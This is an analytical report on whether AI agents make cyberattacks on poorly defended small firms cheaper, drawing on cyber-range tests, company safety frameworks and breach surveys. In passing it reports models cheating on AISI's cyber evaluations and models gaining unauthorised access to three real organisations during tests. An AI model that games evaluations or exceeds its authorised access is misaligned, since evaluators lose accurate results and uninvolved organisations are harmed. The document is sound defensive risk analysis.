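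Human panels can disagree with each other too. In an earlier exercise by some of the same researchers, two groups of experts estimated the chance that someone with AI help could develop working malware. The two groups' estimates differed by almost 17 percentage points on average, according to Lorenz and Fritz. A different panel of nine experts might well have given quite different totals for ransomware.

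All nine scenarios assume that defences stay constant while the attackers' AI improves, and that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI model. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The first is probably more realistic for small firms than for large ones, since a company with a security team can respond sooner. If the scenarios included defenders' responses, the gap between small and large firms might widen.

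A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected more broadly that multiplying four separate factors doesn't capture how the number of attacks should jump once an attack becomes profitable, and level off as victims spend more on defence and the easiest targets run out. The commenter would have asked experts to estimate the total damage directly. SaferAI replied that the lack of such feedback was probably the models' biggest drawback. It defended asking about each factor separately because experts asked about the total may each have a different scenario in mind, and because a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from.

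The estimates also cover very large losses poorly. Murray and colleagues asked for a range around the average damage, which is a poor way to find out about a disaster that might happen once in 20 years. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, models one such disaster, an attack by an AI-assisted worm that spreads by itself and destroys data. The main obstacle it identifies is the rare skill needed to find a flaw in widely used software that lets an attacker in without anybody clicking on anything. Such an attack could threaten well-defended organisations, but its victims can be poorly defended too. WannaCry, one of GovAI's two reference cases, did its damage to computers that had missed an update.

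The estimates are also dated. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of the tasks Anthropic tried it on. Mythos Preview, the model in AISI's tests, followed about six months later. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. SaferAI has not yet checked the results against real incidents, but is now adding incident records and tests on cyber ranges to its risk models.

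## What controlled tests show about weak and hardened targets

The experts in Murray and colleagues' study had to guess what a model's score on separate tasks would mean for an attack on a whole company. Researchers can test part of this directly by putting an AI agent inside a simulated network and seeing how far it gets. By July 2026, the best models could take over a simulated network of about 20 machines in more than half of their attempts. Nobody was defending that network, so the result is more informative about poorly defended organisations than about hardened ones.

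The companies that build the models have mostly worried about threats other than attacks on weak targets. Those that define a dangerous level of cyber capability tend to base it on success against hardened targets or the severity of the attacks.

### What AI companies count as dangerous

Most leading AI companies have a safety framework, a published policy that names the capabilities they consider dangerous. A model that crosses one of the framework's thresholds needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the company from deploying a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the next threshold, "Critical", needs safeguards even during development.

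OpenAI's two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, both refer to strong defences. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking "hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

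OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. In September it judged Astra to be the first model to reach Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

Those tests were of hardened software, but an intruder in a hardened organisation's network, such as a bank's, also has to avoid the people and tools looking for intruders. A small firm runs the same browsers and operating systems as the bank, so an unknown flaw in one of them threatens both, but the small firm is less likely to notice when somebody exploits it.

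Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not mention hardened targets. Its only cyber threshold applies when a model helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Thousands of small break-ins could add up to severe harm, but the words "high impact" suggest that Google means larger attacks. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI research and misalignment, but does not yet cover cyberattacks.

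Google also argues that a model at its cyber threshold probably doesn't need the strictest protection against theft, because automated defences and "social adaptation" could reduce the harm. That may be right for a bank, but it is less reassuring for Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations, which adapt slowly.

Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for cyber capabilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that cyberattacks are not among the policy's four threat models, although they drove more of the changes in that month's risk report than anything else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic tests its models' cyber skills, and in September it described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the strongest it had released in this area, but no score on those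 tests would cross a threshold in the policy. The table of contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the test results for the November models, again lists cyber separately from the policy's evaluations.

So none of the three companies has a threshold for a model that can break into large numbers of poorly defended systems. One reason may be that such a threshold is hard to write. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging. A threshold for weak targets would also be awkward for a company, because some older models would probably already exceed it.

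The gap has mattered less at OpenAI than the wording suggests. OpenAI began planning as though each new model might be High, and it treated one as High two months before any model completed AISI's test on an undefended network. So its safeguards against attacks on strong targets were in place before models could reliably attack weak ones. The gap matters more for models whose developers have weaker safeguards or none.

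### What a cyber range measures

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Ghanem explains that AISI moved on to its own ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring a real intruder might face.

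AISI's main range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps are largely sequential, so an agent that reaches step 16 is halfway through. Each attempt ends after 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial site where computers control physical equipment.

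A cyber range tests whether an agent can complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake, which short challenges cannot show. Murray and colleagues use a simple model in which every step has to succeed independently. In that model, an agent that gets each of the 32 steps right 96.3 per cent of the time finishes three attempts in ten, and one that gets each step right 98.4 per cent of the time finishes six in ten. A gain of about two percentage points per step, which would barely show up in a test of single skills, can therefore double the number of complete takeovers.

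### How far the models get

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The table shows how far several models got on average. Two of them have open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

| Model | Released | Weights | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
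| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | Closed | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 |
| Most capable US models tested by July 2026 | – | Closed | 28.5 |

The figures for the first two models come from AISI's April evaluation. The figure for GLM-5.2 comes from AISI's July comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The last two figures come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

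Published scores for Mythos Preview differ because AISI tested two versions. The first finished three attempts in ten, and AISI reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that a newer version finished six. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first result as two in ten, while AISI's later post gives three.

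Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this closely. A model that finishes three of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and even the difference between three and six could be luck. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck, because the best models' average rose from 16 steps for the February releases to 28.5 for the July releases. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the two most reliable in six and seven of their ten attempts.

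The first version of Mythos Preview failed on the industrial range, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment. The failure is therefore little evidence of how well it could attack that equipment. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

AISI's records of shorter tasks go back further. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a fairly low token limit, this length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about 14-fold growth in 18 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits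 well.

In July AISI reported on its blog that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which may have inflated some of the results. But the models were still making progress on the range when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could expect them to get further.

### Why the missing defenders matter

AISI's April test ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalties for setting off alarms, and AISI had still not added defenders by July. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems, almost the same conclusion AISI had reached about Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (2026), which reports the model's test results, outside testers similarly found that it succeeded on small networks with weak security, no active defences and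 minimal monitoring.

A rough calculation suggests that monitoring could cut an agent's success rate from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent. This assumes that the agent finishes an undefended range in 60 per cent of its attempts, and that defenders have an independent 5 per cent chance of catching and stopping it at each of the 32 steps. The agent would then get through all the steps unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time. If the defenders had only a 1 per cent chance at each step, the success rate would fall to about 43 per cent.

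Real defenders are more likely to notice some steps of an attack than others, and an agent that knew it could be caught might work more quietly, though AISI's results cannot show whether it would. But an organisation with nobody to read its alerts has a roughly zero chance of noticing any given step, so the undefended score does not need to be corrected for detection in its case.

The Last Ones is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a neglected company network that an intruder has already entered. It represents a typical small firm less well, because it is in some ways easier to attack than some real targets. The testers built in a path to complete takeover, which a real network may lack, however badly it is maintained. Many poorly defended computers also have basic antivirus software, because it came with the operating system.

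AISI's range may be harder than a small firm's network in another respect, because an intruder has more machines to work through. A firm with a dozen laptops and a single file server has fewer than 20, and a criminal may not need to control all of them. An agent that gets only a third of the way through the range might be able to do serious damage in a simpler network.

### Cheaper and open models

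An attacker targeting thousands of weak organisations needs a model that is cheap and reliable at routine work. Breaking into a server that is a year behind on its updates doesn't require a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser. The performance of cheaper and open models therefore matters more for poorly defended organisations than that of the most capable models.

Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was far behind the most capable models at attacking hardened software, but much less far behind on an undefended network. AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the undefended simulated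 network, Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, and on average it got slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from five months earlier.

Moonshot AI later released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Once people have their own copies, a developer can no longer watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards also had not stopped it from attempting attacks during the tests. AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on, so the closed models' scores overstate what those customers can do with them. The version of Kimi K3 that criminals can use differs much less from the one tested.

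In its July comparison, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model it had tested by then, was four to seven months behind the closed models. The seven-month figure comes from the cyber ranges, where AISI has fewer tests and considers the evidence weaker. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Open models may not stay this close, because the comparison used closed models released before Mythos Preview, and later ones have improved a great deal. However, open models can threaten weak targets without narrowing the gap further, as long as they reach the level of capability those targets require.

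They also cost less. AISI compared prices for a full attempt at a range and for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Model | Full range attempt | Average cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

Costs per task are comparable only within each pair, because the pairs solved different sets of tasks. In the second pair, the open model was about 45 times cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not among the strongest at the time. But it could do some of the same routine work as Claude Opus 4.5 every time, for 28 cents. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so the true cost of running an open model may differ.

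These prices put rough numbers on the economic argument. Suppose a model costs $85 per attempt and takes over a weak network three times in ten. The attacker also has to buy access to the network first, which cost an average of $439 in 2026, according to The Record. If nobody notices the failed attempts, the attacker can keep trying on the same network, and a takeover costs $439 plus an average of 3.3 attempts at $85, or about $720. If every failure alerts the victim and the attacker has to buy access to another network, the cost rises to about $1,750, so monitoring makes even successful attacks more expensive.

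Either sum is tiny next to the average ransom of $165,000 per victim that Murray and colleagues assumed for firms with 75 to 250 employees. But in the invented example, a successful attack on a small firm left the attacker only $500 after the cost of collecting, so attacking such firms would lose money at either price. A human expert who charged, say, $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours that AISI's range requires, so AI has plausibly removed much of the labour cost, though not the costs of access and of getting paid.

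The right software can also help a weaker model do better. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm set 18 American and Chinese models to attack what it describes as a live corporate network. Only Claude Mythos reached the end unaided. Booz Allen then gave the 15th-placed model an attack harness, which is software that helps a model organise an attack, and that model matched the leader. This suggests that ranking models without harnesses can understate what a criminal could do with a cheap one, especially if somebody else has already written the harness. A single result does not show that harnesses generally close the gap.

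### Novices with chatbots and agents

The tests so far measure what an agent can do when skilled researchers set it up, but the number of new attackers depends on what people without those skills can do with it.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, first tested whether the best chatbots available in August 2025 helped people solve capture-the-flag challenges. Some participants were novices, and others had technical experience, including in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours to work on the challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges.

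In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool in which the model carries out the work itself. Using Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

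The two results are less contradictory than they look. A person using a chatbot still has to understand its advice, type the commands and work out why something failed, while an agent does all of that by itself. If this explains the difference, studies of people using chatbots will badly underestimate what the same people could do with agents, and the expert estimates that draw on such studies may do the same.

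Sperisen and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to assume novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The evidence is indirect, because no novices took part in the second study. The researchers running the agent knew what a successful attack looked like and could tell when the agent was stuck. Players in capture-the-flag challenges also know there is a weakness to find. A real novice would have to choose a target, get past the safeguards on a commercial model or set up an open one, and decide what to do after getting in.

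A randomised trial with agents would resolve some of this uncertainty. Researchers could give half of a group of novices an agent and the other half ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each half break into the same simulated small business. RAND's first study is the closest of the tests here, but it used chatbots that are now more than a year old.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. They suggest that agents could do the same in real organisations that have only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Organisations without security staff seem especially likely to leave that cleanup incomplete.

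### Tests with defences in place

Some tests include defences. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* builds its scenarios from real incidents and runs them on simulated networks with realistic security controls and defensive monitoring. A test like this can measure whether a model makes sensible decisions when it is uncertain and somebody may be watching. How well the results carry over to real networks depends on how good the simulated defences are.

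AISI has also tested several leading models against a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. It reports that every model found weaknesses worth fixing. AISI has engineers and security staff, so this is some evidence that models can find mistakes in fairly well-run systems too. However, the test was meant to help the defenders, and finding a weakness is easier than exploiting it while a security team tries to stop the attack.

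In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. As of 25 November 2026 its blog listed no results from one. Sperisen and colleagues, who call for the same kind of test, say part of the difficulty is that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the result depends on how skilled the defenders are. A model that gets past a tired team might fail against a better one, so a score would mean little without a description of the defence.

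Testing on real networks avoids the limits of simulated ones but can harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. AISI had its own incident later that year. Testers have since had good reason to isolate their experiments more tightly, which makes them safer but probably less realistic.

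Realism matters for weak targets as well. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use, and none of the ranges described here looks much like an ordinary small business. Such a business might have a dozen laptops, email with a large cloud provider, an accounting service that staff log in to from home, and a website built by a contractor who has since left. Getting one working password may be most of an intruder's work. AISI's ranges start after that point and end before the attacker has to pick out valuable files or persuade the owner to pay.

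A cyber range that simulates a small business could be simple. Testers could build one small firm's network, let an AI agent attack it from outside, and then repeat the test with the same agent after switching on automatic updates, a second authentication factor on every account, or both. Comparing the runs would show how much each protection helps against an agent, which a score on an unprotected network cannot show.

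## What breach records and surveys show about small organisations

A cyber range can show whether an agent could take over a neglected network. Breach records and surveys give some idea of how many such networks exist and which ones criminals attack, which a range cannot show. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), about 96 per cent of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew had fewer than 1,000 employees. Nearly all firms are small, so this figure is not strong evidence that criminals single out small firms. Each small firm probably runs a much lower risk than a large one.

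### How Verizon compiles its records

Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators of cyberattacks, police forces and insurers. It adds its own investigations and attacks that victims or criminals have made public. The 2026 edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report covers 31,861 incidents, of which 22,625 were breaches. They affected organisations in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025.

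Verizon or its contributors convert each case into a standard format that records who the attacker was, what they did, what they hit and what harm followed. Most cases need at least seven such details to qualify. When a detail is missing, Verizon leaves the case out of any percentage that depends on it, so the number of cases behind each percentage can vary widely.

This is the largest number of breaches Verizon has ever examined, but crime may not have grown at the same rate. Verizon also gained contributors and collected more cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns. It acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are so plentiful.

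Ransomware featured in 48 per cent of the breaches, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading this as a 48 per cent chance of being hit. The records include only attacks that succeeded, that somebody noticed, and that a contributor heard about.

### How intruders got in

Among breaches not caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of access, 31 per cent began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 per cent the year before. Phishing was the first step in 16 per cent and stolen credentials in 13 per cent. The last figure understates the role of stolen credentials, which intruders used at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches.

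An exploited vulnerability does not prove that the victim was poorly defended, since the flaw may have been a zero-day. CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, and Verizon cites an analysis in which attackers targeted 29 per cent of them before they were disclosed. But attackers also keep using old flaws. They targeted nearly half of the catalogued flaws with recent activity almost every day, and about four-fifths of those dated from before 2024.

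Organisations are slow to fix even the flaws in this catalogue. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38 per cent. They had left 16 per cent entirely unfixed and patched the rest on some machines but not others. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Part of the reason is that the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to deal with, up from 11.

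In each of the four years Verizon compared, 60 to 70 per cent of the catalogued flaws were still open a week after detection. If AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw to a few days, as Murphy and Stone expect, even organisations that patch reasonably quickly will be exposed.

These patching figures come only from organisations that scan their systems for flaws. They leave out, for example, a ten-person firm that has never run a scanner, so they probably overstate how well the average organisation patches.

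The trend in entry routes is less certain than Verizon's figures suggest. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that exploited vulnerabilities started only 18 per cent of attacks, down from 32 per cent. Phishing and malicious emails accounted for half. Sophos asked the victims what had happened, while Verizon drew on investigations and bulk collections that include other kinds of attack. These different methods could explain why the two shares differ, but it's harder to explain why Verizon's rose by about half while Sophos' fell by nearly as much. I would not use either figure to decide whether a small firm should spend more on patching or on email security.

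Verizon reports exploited vulnerabilities in 26 per cent of breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, stolen credentials in 13 per cent and phishing in 9 per cent. It describes many of the ransomware attacks on these organisations as opportunistic. In its view, a victim's compromised password or unpatched device mattered more than its industry or revenue. This fits the economic argument, although Verizon infers the attackers' motives from who the victims were.

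Credential leaks give criminals plenty of passwords to try. In one of Verizon's datasets, small organisations had a median of seven such leaks in a year, against about 20 for larger ones. Among ransomware victims with a known leak, half had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. This does not show that the leaks were connected to the attacks, because a firm with seven leaks a year has one every 52 days on average and would often have had one in that period anyway.

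### Breaches that involve a supplier

A third party was involved in 48 per cent of all breaches, up from 30 per cent a year earlier, and in 55 per cent of breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly. It includes break-ins at suppliers that store the victim's data or whose connections or passwords lead into the victim's network, and most attacks that exploit a flaw in software the victim bought.

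Because of that last category, the 48 per cent overlaps heavily with the 31 per cent that began with an exploited vulnerability. A firm that failed to patch its firewall can count as the victim of a third-party breach, even if the manufacturer issued the patch months earlier.

In other cases the victim could have done little to prevent the breach. In 2025, attackers stole access keys from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool, and used them to take its customers' data from Salesforce, the platform where those customers stored it. One break-in like this can produce hundreds of victims of every size, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how well any of them defended their own systems.

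Moving to a large provider, as CISA recommends, therefore removes the risk of a neglected server but adds the risk of sharing a supplier with thousands of other firms. The move is probably still worthwhile for a small firm with nobody to look after a server. However, suppliers can also be slow to fix security problems. In one of Verizon's datasets, only 23 per cent of them had completely fixed missing or faulty multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, fixing half of the problems took almost eight months.

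### What the 96 per cent leaves out

Verizon gives the 96 per cent figure only for ransomware cases "where we have information on the organization size", and it does not say how many cases that is. Its totals for all kinds of attack show how often the size is missing:

| | Under 1,000 employees | 1,000 or more | Size unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 7,257 | 528 | 24,076 | 31,861 |
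| Breaches | 7,153 | 466 | 15,006 | 22,625 |

Verizon did not know the victim's size in about three-quarters of incidents and two-thirds of breaches. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* says, based on the same report, that at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Axios evidently divided the 7,257 small victims by all 31,861 incidents, including those of unknown size, which gives 23 per cent. Dividing by only the 7,785 incidents of known size gives 93 per cent.

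Small organisations could account for anywhere from 32 per cent of breaches, if every victim of unknown size were large, to 98 per cent, if every one were small.

The cases in which the victim's size is known are not a random sample either. Verizon knew the size in 85 per cent of incidents at wholesalers but in under 5 per cent of those in public administration. Figures based on these cases are therefore much more informative about wholesalers than about town councils.

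Outsiders seeking money carried out nearly all of the breaches that Verizon lists for small organisations. Across the whole dataset, insiders were involved in 12 per cent of breaches, often by mistake. Staff at small firms must sometimes make mistakes too, such as emailing a customer's file to the wrong person. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Verizon's records on small organisations come largely from collections of criminal attacks, which would not include such mistakes.

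Small organisations make up 94 per cent of the victims of known size in breaches of all kinds. Their share of ransomware victims is only slightly higher and is below their share of all firms, although Verizon concludes that ransomware affects them disproportionately.

### A small firm's risk compared with a large one's

To compare the risks, one has to divide each group's share of the victims by its share of all firms:

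relative risk of a small firm = (small share of victims ÷ small share of firms) ÷ (large share of victims ÷ large share of firms)

Suppose that 99 per cent of firms are small and that they make up 96 per cent of victims. A small firm then runs about a quarter of the risk of a large one, since (96 ÷ 99) ÷ (4 ÷ 1) is about 0.24.

Verizon's cut-off for a small firm is 1,000 employees. US Census Bureau counts put about 99.8 per cent of firms with employees below that size, rather than 99 per cent. The calculation becomes (96 ÷ 99.8) ÷ (4 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.05, so a small firm's risk is roughly a twentieth of a large firm's.

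This figure is rough because it compares victims from around the world with American firms and leaves out victims of unknown size. Small errors in the data would also change it considerably. If small firms made up 98 per cent of victims, a small firm's risk would be a tenth of a large firm's, and if they made up 90 per cent, it would be less than a fiftieth. But small firms would have to make up more than 99.8 per cent of victims before each faced a higher risk than a large firm.

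A survey of a random sample of firms avoids some of these problems, because it includes firms that nobody attacked. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission one every year. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 about the previous 12 months. DSIT counts businesses with 250 or more employees as large, a much lower cut-off than Verizon's.

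| | Micro (1–9 employees) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed any breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Victim of a cybercrime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

By this measure, a micro business has about a third of the risk of a large one. Verizon's data also shows a lower risk for smaller firms, but the gap there is far larger. One reason is that the survey mostly picks up phishing, which affected 93 per cent of the businesses that suffered a cybercrime and reaches firms of every size. Verizon's records contain more serious attacks, and large companies are more likely to call in the investigators and insurers who supply those records. For serious attacks, the true ratio may well lie between a twentieth and a third.

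This does not mean that small firms are better defended. Large companies have more money, more staff to deceive and more systems to attack, and they detect more of the attacks against them. On the economic argument, this pattern should hold while attacks are expensive, but the gap in risk should narrow if AI makes them much cheaper.

Comparing risk per employee, as well as per firm, also makes sense. If a company with 2,000 employees is 20 times as likely to be attacked as a firm with ten, the small firm suffers ten times as many attacks per employee, because the large one has 200 times the staff.

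### How well small organisations are prepared

The UK survey also covers defences. It found that 34 per cent of businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, up from 32 per cent in the earlier edition that Murphy and Stone cited. The share that require two-factor authentication on at least some systems has risen from 40 to 47 per cent, and the share that gave staff any cybersecurity training in the past year is still 19 per cent.

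These averages mostly describe very small businesses, because most businesses are very small. The update policy exists at 56 per cent of medium businesses and 73 per cent of large ones. For two-factor authentication, the figure rises from 43 per cent of micro businesses to 79 per cent of medium and 90 per cent of large ones. Other measures show a similar gap:

| | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
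|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Has a formal cybersecurity policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Reviews the risks from its immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Pays an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

The last row shows that many small and medium businesses have hired outside help for security work that a large company's own staff would do, so a business without security employees may still have some protection. Micro businesses are less likely to have this help, and only 3 per cent of those surveyed had someone in a dedicated IT role looking after security.

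A missing policy can also make a business look less secure than it is. A café whose two laptops update automatically may be better patched than a manufacturer with a written policy and old machines. One large manufacturer told the interviewers that its machines relied on software too old to meet the government's basic security standard. For the smallest firms, whether updates install automatically is probably a better guide to security than training and policies.

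Survey answers can also make defences look stronger than they are. A business counts as having two-factor authentication if it requires it for any network or application, so its other accounts may be unprotected. In Sophos' survey, 97 per cent of the organisations whose attack began with compromised credentials had multi-factor authentication of some kind. Sophos' incident responders, who can check for themselves, found it missing where it mattered in 59 per cent of their cases.

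Some respondents also didn't know the answers. The interviewers spoke to the person most responsible for cybersecurity at each business, yet 22 per cent of them could not say whether the business had cyber insurance.

Even with these reservations, the first condition set out at the start, that attackers can reach many poorly defended systems, seems to be met. DSIT's estimates imply a population of about 1.4 million businesses. If 53 per cent of them have no two-factor authentication, a stolen password may be enough to get into roughly 750,000 businesses in the UK alone.

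### Whether size helps once an attack has begun

In a Sophos survey of ransomware victims, 34 per cent of organisations with 100 to 250 employees said they had stopped the attack before the criminals could lock any data or demand money, compared with 46 per cent of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees.

The difference is probably not due to chance. If the groups are treated as random samples, with 218 organisations in the smallest and 401 in the largest, the gap of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about eight points either way. But success does not rise steadily with size. The smallest organisations did worse than the rest and the largest did slightly better, while the three groups in between had success rates of 43, 42 and 40 per cent, in ascending order of size.

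A shortage of staff explains only part of this. Among the smallest organisations, 43 per cent blamed the attack partly on having too few people monitoring their systems, compared with 40 per cent of the largest and lower shares of the groups in between.

Sophos sells firewalls, security software and monitoring services, and its report recommends such products. An outside research company, Vanson Bourne, carried out the survey, which gives some protection against bias in the answers, but Sophos chose the questions and wrote the conclusions. The survey cannot support the statement on Sophos's website that small businesses carry a disproportionate share of the damage, because every organisation in it had already suffered an attack and Sophos decided in advance roughly how many of each size to include. Readers can use the results to compare how victims fared, but not how often firms of different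 sizes become victims.

Even the smallest organisations in the Sophos survey, with 100 to 250 employees, are larger than nearly all British businesses. So this survey also leaves out the ten-person firm with an unattended server. Such a firm would probably do worse than 34 per cent, but Sophos provides no evidence either way.

Counting victims is not enough to show where most of the harm falls, because large organisations tend to pay much larger ransoms. Sophos found a median payment of $50,000 among organisations with revenue below $50 million and $1.29 million among those with revenue of $1.1 billion to $5 billion. If 96 small victims and four large ones paid these amounts, in line with Verizon's split, the small ones would pay $4.8 million in total and the large ones about $5.2 million. Real totals would differ, since a median does not reflect the size of the largest payments and not every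 victim pays, but four large victims could plausibly pay as much as 96 small ones.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

Most attacks never reach a database like Verizon's. In the UK survey, only 40 per cent of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Businesses can't report attacks they don't notice, and small firms presumably miss more of them because they are less likely to monitor their systems.

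Verizon's records probably miss most ransomware attacks. They contain about 10,900 breaches involving ransomware worldwide. In DSIT's survey, about 1 per cent of British businesses reported experiencing a ransomware attack, which would be some 14,000 businesses in Britain alone. The British estimate is shaky because it rests on roughly 20 respondents and may include attacks that failed, but it would have to be far too high for Verizon to have captured most attacks.

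Records of ransomware can also include attacks that never happened. Gangs publish lists of victims to pressure them and impress other criminals. When Verizon compared these lists with payments to the gangs' cryptocurrency wallets, the median gang had received money from only about 9 per cent of the victims it named. In Verizon's other data, 31 per cent of victims paid. Verizon suspects that gangs invented some of the victims or recycled them from old attacks. The lists omit some victims who paid quickly, which would also lower the percentage.

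Mandatory reporting would help, but it may not reach the smallest firms. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses to report any ransom payment within 72 hours, but only if they have an annual turnover of at least A$3 million or operate critical infrastructure. The UK survey also excludes sole traders, and the only public bodies it covers are schools, colleges and universities.

Most of the unrecorded attacks are probably minor. British businesses reported a median cost of £0 for their most disruptive breach or attack, and only one in 20 reported a cost above £4,000. For cybercrimes other than phishing, the median was £250. Most attacks therefore seem to cost far less than the $0.8 million per successful ransomware attack that Murray and colleagues assumed for somewhat larger firms. That assumption could still be right, because DSIT acknowledges that a survey of this size cannot reliably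 measure rare and very expensive attacks. Firms that went bankrupt after an attack are also unlikely to take part in the survey.

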